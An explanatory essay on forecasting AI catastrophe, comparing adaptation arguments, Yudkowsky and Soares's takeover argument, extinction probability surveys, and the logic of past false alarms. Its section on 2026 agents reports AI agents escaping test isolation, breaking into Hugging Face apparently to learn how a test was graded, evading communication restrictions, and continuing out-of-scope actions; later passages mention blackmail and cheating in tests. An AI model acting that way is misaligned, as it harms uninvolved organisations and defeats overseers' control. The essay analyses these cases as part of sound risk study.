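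They put the main defences against misuse outside the AI model. A model can't detect whether a persuasive email it is asked to write is for marketing or for fraud, but email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud regardless of who or what wrote the email. They also want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that societies need to adapt to advanced AI as well as control its development.

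*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital having decided to adopt it, and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update and was back in use soon afterwards. AI companies matter most in this argument because they can use a new model on the day they finish it. If the model speeds up their research, slow adoption by hospitals and factories won't delay more dangerous systems.

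AI Futures Project also argues that the case for adaptation assumes technology will stay fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. But a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after twenty hours. The delay therefore reflects how much data AI needs to learn a skill, and that amount could change.

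Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their claim in two ways. In their 2026 essay, they say that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption is therefore a reason to expect gradual effects on jobs, but it doesn't protect against misuse, the risk of which depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. And in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The forecast is therefore conditional on no such break occurring, and forecasters disagree most about whether one will.

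### The case that adaptation comes too late

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argue the opposite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They forecast that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding. A superintelligence is an AI far better than people at almost every mental task. They don't say when this will happen, and they compare their forecast to knowing that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will end up.

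Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how developers make AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a modern system performs well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and many different goals could produce the same good performance. A far more capable system would then pursue whatever goals it had ended up with in ways its developers never tested. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might interfere, so they think a superintelligence would have reason to take control and would succeed.

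Adaptation fails in this account because it requires people to survive their mistakes and learn from them. Engineers made aircraft safe by studying crashes, but tests on weaker AI systems might not show how a system will behave once it is strong enough to defeat humans, and after that nobody gets a second attempt. Rapid progress also leaves less time to adapt. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, as several forecasters now assume, it will grow 512-fold in the three years a law might take to come into force.

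Critics, including the philosopher William MacAskill, reply that the book's argument relies on a sudden jump from weak systems to unstoppable ones. If capability grows in smaller steps, developers can study systems nearly as strong as the next ones and use trusted AI to check newer AI. An imperfectly aligned system might also bargain with people rather than risk trying to seize power. This is a strong reply to the book's near-certainty, but it is less reassuring about the risk in general, because it depends on developers noticing problems and slowing down while they compete to be first.

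The book explicitly limits its forecast to "anything like current methods". This holds safety techniques fixed, so the forecast would remain untested if researchers found much better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect that to happen in time, and they want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. If governments agreed to one, the forecast would be self-defeating, but it would be hard to show that the disaster would have happened without the halt.

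### Extinction probabilities

Most other forecasters give probabilities well below near-certainty. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and had them spend months trying to persuade each other. The table compares their median estimates with later ones.

| Who | Event | Estimate |
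|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Eleven sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
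| Eleven worried forecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Nine forecasters, 2023 | AI kills most of humanity by 2200 | 30.5% |

The Irish Times reports the last figure. It also reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that everyone would be dead by 2030 above 10%. These estimates cover different events and periods, which explains part of the spread. But the tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their medians still differ by a factor of eight. The superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to raise their figure, but only modestly, because capability is just the first step toward harm.

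AI Impacts' 2023 survey of more than 2,700 researchers shows how much the wording of a question matters. One set of researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. Another set gave a median of 10% that this would happen specifically because people couldn't control AI. The second outcome is included in the first and can't be more likely, so at least one of the medians must be far from correct.

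The eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters spent about eight weeks discussing their disagreement and barely changed their estimates. They were much closer on a broader question, the chance of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how fast AI could do such damage.

### Where could such a number come from?

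Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to basing public policy on estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI, though they accept such forecasts as academic work and as a possible help to companies. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An inductive estimate is based on similar past events, such as the car crashes an insurer counts, but AI has never caused an extinction, and they consider the proposed comparisons too remote. A deductive estimate comes from a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids this way because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, but no such model exists for technological progress and government policy.

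That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's own judgement. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting.

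Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record of ordinary forecasts can't show skill at judging rare events, so even an excellent record isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained number for one. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability, and another who does the same but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better Brier score.

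That figure assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, a rough calculation gives about 80,000 forecasts, and only the 800 or so about events with a chance below 1% would matter. Skill at judging rare events is therefore measurable in principle. But nobody has such a record for catastrophes, and skill at judging other rare events might not carry over to AI.

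They also say that when forecasters are unsure, the scoring rules push them toward the high end of their range. For example, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should answer the average, 0.505%, which is about half the high estimate but about 50 times the low one. This is less of a flaw than it sounds, because the average is also the right number to act on.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, try to build an estimate from smaller judgements. They describe four ways for humanity to survive:

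- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that don't.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 90% each it is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is 66%. The three philosophers think that anyone who puts the risk below 5% must be very confident in some of the four. For example, someone who gives the first two a combined 80% chance of saving humanity must give the last two a combined chance of at least 75% if the first two fail.

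The method makes disagreements easier to locate, but the result depends heavily on how one divides the problem. Adding a fifth way to survive, also with a 50% chance, would halve the risk to 3%. Cappelen and his colleagues look ahead a few thousand years and count a severe loss of human autonomy as destruction, so their figures should be higher than an estimate of extinction by 2100. Their method combines estimates for each part of the problem into an overall estimate, but the estimates for the parts are still subjective.

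The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid estimating the risk, because any decision about how much to spend on reducing it implies an estimate. A rough estimate is enough for some of these decisions. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. It is worth the money if that chance is above 0.02%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both well above that. If the programme cost $100 billion, the chance would have to exceed 2%, so the programme would be worth the money on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

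Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody knows whether a given policy would halve the risk. They think restricting powerful AI to a few companies could even raise it, since one leak or breakthrough would defeat the defence. They also argue that a government should limit its citizens' freedom only for reasons they can accept, and that a guess is not such a reason. Both arguments are stronger against bans and licences than against spending on hospital security, which Narayanan and Kapoor support. But their advice to hold off on restrictions also implies that they judge the risk low enough to wait, even though they decline to estimate it numerically.

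*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between kinds of uncertainty and calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. Its example is an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. This is a good argument for doing the research, but it doesn't justify ignoring a 2% risk in the meantime, especially if the answer might arrive only after someone has built the system.

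### Harm forecasts that have come due

It is too early to score any forecast of extinction by 2100, but several warnings of lesser harm from AI can now be checked. The table lists well-known examples, so it can't show how often such warnings are right.

| Warning | Who made it, and how firmly | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will misuse GPT-2 to produce fake text | OpenAI, 2019: a concern, with no probability | No date | Little known misuse of GPT-2, more of later models |
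| AI will outperform radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: "completely obvious" | 2021, perhaps 2026 | AI reads some scans well, but radiologists are in greater demand |
| False information, including deepfakes, will disrupt elections | World Economic Forum survey, January 2024: top global risk for two years, no probability | 2024–2026 | Many fakes in 2024, no good evidence that they decided a major election |
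| AI will help many more people carry out biological attacks | Dario Amodei, 2023: a "substantial risk" | 2025–2026 | No known attack; little measured help to novices from mid-2025 models |
| AI agents will act outside their instructions | Several researchers since 1960: argued from how such systems work, no probability | No date | It happened repeatedly in 2026 |

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was mostly a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, and people often cite it as one. But OpenAI had presented the delay as an experiment in caution, and fraudsters and propagandists used later, better models for the purposes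 it had listed.

Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, was much more definite. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. By 2025 American hospitals were offering a record number of training places in radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton then said he had meant only reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was partly right about images. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, AI cut the work of reading scans by 44% without missing more cancers. But his forecast assumed that neither the job nor the demand for scans would change, while radiologists also consult other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and demand kept growing.

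The forecasts about elections rested on a similar mistake about voters. Fakes circulated in 2024, including phone calls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in a primary. But the false claims people share mostly fit what they already believe, and people can produce such claims without AI. The title of a study of 78 election deepfakes, listed among Narayanan and Kapoor's essays in *At a glance*, says that political misinformation "is not an AI Problem". That goes too far as a general rule, because 78 known cases from one year are weak evidence about private messages or about better fakes in later elections. The warnings also drew attention away from people whom deepfakes were already hurting. A 2019 count found that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, nearly all made without the consent of the women they showed.

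The warning about biology is the hardest to judge. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the US Senate in July 2023 that within two or three years AI might supply the knowledge that most people would need to make biological weapons but lack. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. In results published in February 2026, four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 without it.

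So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. This is evidence against a dramatic effect on novices in mid-2025. The trial didn't measure what newer models can do or how much AI helps people who already have training. Treating its result as lasting reassurance would again assume that technology stays fixed.

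A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how a capability can arrive before forecasters expect it while the harm remains uncertain. Biosecurity experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. They thought it would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a team of leading virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most expected that to happen after 2030, but a model appeared to have done it already. The experts thought stronger safeguards could bring the risk back to 0.4%. As with forecasts of nuclear war, a few years without such an epidemic would hardly test these estimates.

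### The agents of 2026

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might pursue a goal in ways their makers didn't want. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would try to gain resources and avoid being switched off. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, described less dramatic failures, such as a system that exploits a flaw in how it is scored or does damage on the way to its goal. None of these warnings included a date or a probability. By 2016 there were also small examples of such failures, including an AI player in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race.

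In 2026 much more capable systems behaved this way outside a game. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test was graded. Other agents used an old website to communicate despite restrictions, or attacked a public software repository. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. The newsletter *Against Moloch 38* quotes an agent that noted an action was outside its intended scope, then decided to continue because other agents were doing it.

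The 2016 paper described this mechanism best. The agents appear to have been trying to do well on a test, and nothing made public shows that they sought power for its own sake. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, but not their claim that the result will be extinction, since these agents were caught and the damage was limited. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, and the company replaced the credentials, tightened its controls and reported the attack to the police.

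The incidents also count against parts of the case for adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, not while companies develop it, and that organizations would catch bad behaviour by testing systems before trusting them. In July 2026 the test itself harmed a company that had no part in it. They also expected that agents trained to maximize a single score over a long period would prove "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. Agents that can break into a well-known technology company are effective enough to be dangerous, whether or not their training fits that description exactly.

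Kapoor and Narayanan now describe their view of such incidents as "a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities". People in AI safety mostly see a failure of alignment, because the agents should not have wanted to break out. On the security view, the main fault is that the agents were able to break out. The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different forecasts. If weak isolation was the main cause, better isolation should make such incidents rarer even as agents improve, but if the agents' goals were the main cause, more capable agents will keep finding ways around new barriers. RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, which would fit either explanation if companies fix their security too slowly.

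These agents acted without hospitals or voters having to change their habits, so the warning about them came true as soon as they were capable enough and had a way out. The forecasts about radiologists and elections failed largely because people didn't respond to AI as the forecasters expected. Forecasts of harm that depend on widespread adoption have so far come true late, if at all.

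## Do past false alarms make an AI catastrophe less likely?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed, and put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" above 10%. Critics responded with lists of predicted disasters that never happened. How much such a list should lower an estimate of AI risk depends on how the critic chose the cases and what the new forecast claims.

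### What Coxon and Hubinger claimed

Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints both statements, which differ more than much of the coverage suggested. Coxon gave a date of about 2030 without a probability, while Hubinger gave a 10% probability for the ten years ending in 2036. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date and asked why anyone should still pay into a pension. If the risk is spread evenly over the ten years, Hubinger's figure implies about a 4% chance by 2030.

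Hubinger called the risk of extinction from existing models low, and Coxon told CNN that there was none "right now", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Both men fear a superintelligence that emerges once AI systems improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. Coxon thinks this could happen soon, and Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* (2026) quotes him warning that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already".

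Prospect reports that Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on British television, and complains that journalists hardly asked what the two researchers' authority rested on. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejects the claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2030, but accepts that Coxon is well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. Marcus adds that some of Coxon's other claims are speculative or outside his expertise.

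### The argument in its best form

CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. That can't be right as a statement about warnings in general, because some of them came true and others prevented the harm. A more careful critic could argue as follows:

1. For a century, well-informed people have forecast that some technology or its side effects would soon destroy civilization.
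2. None of those forecasts has come true, although many seemed well founded at the time.
3. Forecasts of AI catastrophe arise in much the same way and rely on similar reasoning.
4. Nobody has direct evidence about superintelligent AI that is strong enough to set this forecast apart.

The critic concludes that the AI forecast is probably wrong too, and that its chance of being right is closer to the success rate of earlier forecasts than to the forecasters' own estimates.

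The political scientist John Mueller, who also doubts that luck prevented a third world war, gives historical examples to support the first two premises. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) cites a British prime minister who said after the First World War that the next one would wipe out European civilization; H. G. Wells, who thought the end of everything we call life was near; and Hans Morgenthau, who forecast nuclear war. Mueller writes that when the Cold War ended, the alarmists moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and then to AI.

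Most of the people Mueller quotes feared the same thing, another great war, so his list contains fewer independent false alarms than it seems to. The peaceful end of the Cold War alone refutes nearly all the later predictions. The earliest was wrong about civilization but was hardly a false alarm, since the Second World War killed more than 60 million people. Mueller also agrees with a newspaper editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If restraint prevented a nuclear war, the record supports restraining AI and is only weak evidence that AI needs no restraint.

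The computer scientist Ben Recht supports the third premise by comparing methods instead of outcomes. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) argues that World3 and scenarios such as *AI 2027* both use an exponential trend, a computer model and a set of charts to make a contestable story look like objective science. The comparison is a fair warning about charts, but it adds little to the list of failures because World3's main forecast can't yet be judged right or wrong.

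Recht also calls the AI scenarios "design documents, not forecasts", since they describe what companies with trillions of dollars are trying to build. This weakens the argument from past failures. Paul Ehrlich had no control over harvests, and Meadows and her colleagues had none over industry, but AI companies can direct money and staff toward achieving the capabilities forecast. Such plans can still fail, as orders for nuclear reactors did. But a forecast, or at least the part about capability, deserves more credence if a rich industry is working to fulfil it than if it merely extends a curve.

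### Coffee, printing and trains

In a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander criticized the simplest version of the argument, which infers from a single false alarm that AI is safe. His example was the argument in a popular thread that people were once wrong to fear coffee, so people who fear AI are wrong too. Alexander replied that everyone already knew false alarms happen, so one more example shouldn't change anyone's mind.

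The value of a false alarm as evidence depends on how the critic found it. Suppose one person thinks that 90% of alarms are false and another thinks that 40% are. If they pick an alarm at random and it proves false, that result is 2.25 times as likely if the first person is right, so it is modest evidence for the first view. But a critic who searches history until he finds a false alarm will find one whichever view is right, so his example favours neither.

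Alexander applies the same standard to his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That shows only that an expert can be wrong to call something impossible. To go further, someone would have to show that experts make this mistake more often than they correctly call something impossible, as they did with perpetual motion. Likewise, anyone who says that people often panic over nothing has to show that such panics outnumber ignored dangers like tobacco and leaded petrol. Alexander doubts that anybody has done this. Allan Mazur's sample of 31 controversies comes close to doing so, and 18 of its warnings were true.

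Even the fear of coffee is a poor example of a false alarm. Rulers disliked coffee houses because they thought people would plot revolution there, and Alexander notes that people did so in both England and France.

A longer list has the same defect if its author draws it from technologies that people now consider safe. In a public debate in 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun cited old fears about writing, the printing press and trains. If 60 out of 100 feared technologies prove safe and a critic takes every example from those 60, the list will contain only false alarms, however the other 40 turned out. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the cases that passed an earlier test. The critic can't know that AI belongs on the list without already knowing that it is safe.

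Neither objection is strong against someone who counts every forecast of the end of civilization, because none has come true, so the count can't have left out a success. Alexander grants that an unbiased survey would be some evidence, but he thinks we usually have much better evidence about whether something is dangerous. We do for coffee, because doctors can test its effects on people who drink it. Nobody can yet test a superintelligence, so the historical record deserves more weight here than he gives it.

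### What a quiet decade would show

Mueller jokes at the end that if humanity is still here in ten years, those who forecast a 10% risk will be free to claim that they were 90% right. He has noticed a difficulty that also arose with forecasts of nuclear war, that years without a catastrophe barely count as evidence against a forecast that gave it a low probability.

Compare the 10% forecast with one of 0.1%. The chance of surviving the decade is 0.90 on the first forecast and 0.999 on the second, so survival multiplies the odds of the first against the second by

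0.90/0.999 ≈ 0.90.

Someone who began with even odds between the 10% forecast and a 0.1% forecast would still give the 10% forecast a 47% chance of being right. The table repeats the calculation for other forecasts, each compared with a forecast of 0.1%.

| Forecast risk for the decade | Odds multiplied by | Confidence in it, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 49.8% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 47% |
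| 50% | 0.50 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% |

If the risk stayed the same, it would take about 22 quiet decades for the odds of the 10% forecast to fall to one in ten. A single quiet decade would be strong evidence only against forecasts of near-certain disaster, which is why Mueller can say that Morgenthau's certainty damaged his credibility. Even those forecasts are tested only when their conditions are met. For example, a decade in which nobody builds a superintelligence would not test Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast.

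### Nobody records an extinction

Some people think that humanity's survival so far is no evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. The political scientist Ryan Briggs pointed out that predictions of the end of the world have always failed. The blog Cold Button Issues replied that living people will always find this to be so, because nobody would be left to notice if such a prediction had come true.

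*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a toy model. Suppose a disaster had a probability *P* of striking at some time in the past, and that if it struck, the chance that people would still exist today was *Q*. Among all the possible histories that contain people today, the share in which the disaster struck is

*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. People who judged the danger by how often it appeared in their own past would, on average, underestimate it by a factor of more than five.

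One reader of the blog doubted that we should adjust our estimate of how common disasters are to account for our having survived. Suppose someone flips a biased coin many times, and each time it lands heads, a machine may paint a blue tile red. People whose tile is still blue will on average have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias predicts. But the number of heads they counted is still the best guide to the bias, and once they know that number, the tile's colour gives them no further information. The reader argued that, in the same way, once we know which disasters have happened, the fact that we exist shouldn't change our estimate. The blogger answered that people can see a red tile but can't observe their own extinction. The reader accepted this difference but didn't see why it should change the calculation.

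Whether survival counts as evidence hardly matters for the AI forecasts. If it counts as ordinary evidence, a decade without a catastrophe multiplies the odds of a 10% forecast against a 0.1% forecast by 0.90, whereas giving it no weight leaves them unchanged.

The dispute matters more for long records. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers fears that a particle collider could set off a process that destroys the Earth. Similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years, but the Earth's survival doesn't by itself show that the risk is low, because any observer would find that their own planet had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this bias by using the Earth's age. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours, before the disasters had time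 to strike. They concluded that such disasters strike a given planet less than once in about a billion years. The method works only for disasters unrelated to human activity, so it can't give a similar limit for AI.

Observer selection doesn't explain the best-known false alarms either because, as with C. P. Snow's, many people would have survived the predicted disaster. Another reader of the blog pointed out that even for extinction, if the world were dangerous, there should be traces of disasters that killed nearly everyone, and scientists know of few if any.

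### Twenty false alarms

Suppose a historian finds 20 forecasts of the end of civilization, and all of them have failed. What chance should she give the next one? A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offers an answer. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no successes in 20 trials, that is

1/22 ≈ 4.5%.

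The rule starts by treating every possible success rate *p*, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. The chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰, so high values of *p* lose nearly all their weight. The average of the values that remain is

∫*p*(1 − *p*)²⁰ d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)²⁰ d*p* = (1/462)/(1/21) = 1/22.

The answer is close to the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023, and about twelve times the superforecasters' 0.38%. To reach 0.1% with this rule, the historian would need 998 false alarms. So even if every past alarm was false, that record alone doesn't justify calling the danger negligible.

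But it isn't good evidence for 4.5% either. That number depends partly on the starting assumption, which gives the first alarm a 50% chance of being right. Another starting assumption that statisticians often use, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, gives 2.4%. The rule also doesn't specify a time period, while Hubinger's 10% is for ten years.

A worse problem is that the rule assumes all 20 forecasts had the same unknown chance of being right and that none depended on another. Mueller's examples break the second assumption. The result also changes with how a critic counts the forecasts, even when recounting adds no information about AI. If the 20 forecasts turn out to concern only five separate dangers, removing the duplicates raises the estimated risk to 1/7, or 14%. Adding 80 trivial panics about coffee and bicycles to the original 20 lowers it to 1/102, or about 1%.

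The first condition also fails, because the earlier forecasts were wrong for different reasons, and a rule that only counts failed forecasts ignores those reasons. Forecasts of famine were wrong largely because farmers raised their yields. Forecasts that many countries would acquire nuclear weapons were wrong largely because most governments didn't want them. Neither fact makes it easier to control a machine that plans better than people do.

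### Which past cases resemble AI?

The answer depends heavily on which reference class someone chooses, meaning the set of past cases they compare a new one with. The table applies Laplace's rule to four reference classes.

| Reference class | Cases | Came true | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the end of civilization (the historian's 20) | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| The same forecasts, grouped into five dangers | 5 | 0 | 14% |
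| Mazur's public warnings, 1948–1971 | 31 | 18 | 58% |
| Other human species that shared the world with ours | 4 | 4 died out | 83% |

The last row is a comparison that worried people sometimes make. At least four other kinds of human, including the Neanderthals, were alive 100,000 years ago. All are now extinct, though researchers disagree about how much our species contributed. A reassuring comparison is just as easy to find. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of roughly 0.01% a century. These estimates concern different events, so averaging them would be a mistake, but people have offered each as a guide to the same question.

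In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, reposted in 2026 with a new introduction), Narayanan and Kapoor reject all comparisons of AI risk with past events. They object that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths have no bearing on whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it. They suggest that the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20% for car insurance, but changes it by orders of magnitude for AI.

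Philip Tetlock is more hopeful about forecasting unusual events. By 2015 no country had left the euro, but he thought a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. These comparisons work because each shares some causes with a Greek exit, such as governments running out of time or money. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction by AI is much less like any past event than a Greek exit was.

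If they are right, their objection applies equally to the argument from past failures. A list of false alarms is also a reference class, and it too contains no machine more capable than its makers. Someone who rejects Hubinger's 10% because no comparison supports it can't use Ehrlich's mistakes to support 0.1%.

### Judging the forecaster and judging the mechanism

Suppose an inspector has condemned ten bridges, and all of them then stood for decades. When he condemns an eleventh, a driver who knows nothing else about it should worry less than the inspector does. But if he produces a photograph of a cracked support, an engineer can examine the crack, and she will learn almost nothing from the other ten bridges about whether it will spread.

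Past false alarms give the most reason to discount a warning when the only evidence of danger is that somebody is alarmed. Palladium argues that since the First World War, demand for technological apocalypses has far exceeded supply, with one replacing another in public discussion. If so, alarm is common whether or not the danger is real. Suppose an expert would sound the alarm 80% of the time when a danger was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't. Hearing the alarm would then multiply the odds of danger by only 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, raising a 1% estimate to about 1.3%.

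Several critics of the September claims reason this way. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are partly wishful and that some of the talk may be marketing. Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* mocks most technology panics but says that alarms from the people building the technology are new. Drexler, who first described grey goo and was also nanotechnology's best-known advocate, is a partial precedent. Still, AI insiders have knowledge of unreleased models that Ehrlich, as an outsider, didn't have of wheat. That makes them more reliable on how fast AI is improving than on whether a society could contain it.

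Briggs compared the AI story to religious prophecy, and thinks it follows the same outline suspiciously closely. But he liked one reader's suggestion that the risk might still be real, and that people fit it into a familiar story because they have no better way to describe it. Even Palladium accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from the trend.

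In the engineer's situation, past failed forecasts are useful only where the new argument repeats an old mistake. Ehrlich's record counts against a forecast of AI catastrophe that assumes nobody will respond to early damage. The history of famine and copper doesn't test the assumption that a capable system could hide its flaws until nobody could correct them, though experiments on AI systems might.

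### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory cannot be tested, because it makes no clear predictions about present systems and explains every observation afterwards. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendliness is weak evidence, because developers train for it. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

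The two sides also disagree about what bad behaviour by AI systems shows. Yudkowsky and Soares see cases such as blackmail in a test and cheating on programming tasks as signs of alien drives. Their critics answer that blackmail and cheating are typically human. One reader of the essay thought this missed the point, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also be a disaster.

If bad behaviour by an AI is evidence for a theory, good behaviour must be evidence against it, though the two can differ in strength. Suppose a test would reveal bad behaviour 30% of the time if the theory is right and 10% if it is wrong. One bad result then triples the theory's odds, and one good result multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore reasonably call friendly behaviour weak evidence, but they shouldn't ignore it, and a long series of good results on well-designed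 tests should make them much less confident in their theory.

If the charge is fair and the theory predicts nothing about today's systems, it can't have been wrong about them, so the charge doesn't make it another failed forecast. Barnett and his colleagues also have to reason from weaker systems to stronger ones. Like William MacAskill, they expect capability to grow in small steps, and they think developers can keep finding and fixing problems as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Their example of a middle step is Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. The break-ins of July 2026 came after their essay but don't settle the question, because the essay had already named reward hacking, in which a system games its own scoring, among the most plausible risks.

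### Predictions that would separate the two sides

An event tests a dispute only if the two sides give it different probabilities. A faster AI researcher would surprise people who expect slow progress, but not Barnett and his colleagues, who also expect capable AI and think people will keep control of it. The table turns some of the vaguer claims into questions a referee could settle. The wordings and most of the dates are suggestions, and none of the people named has agreed to them.

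| Prediction | Due | More likely according to | Less likely according to |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a sealed copy of a large network, a group of AI agents takes over most of the machines | September 2027 | Amodei, who warned that a swarm might soon be able to take over the internet | People who expect defences to keep up |
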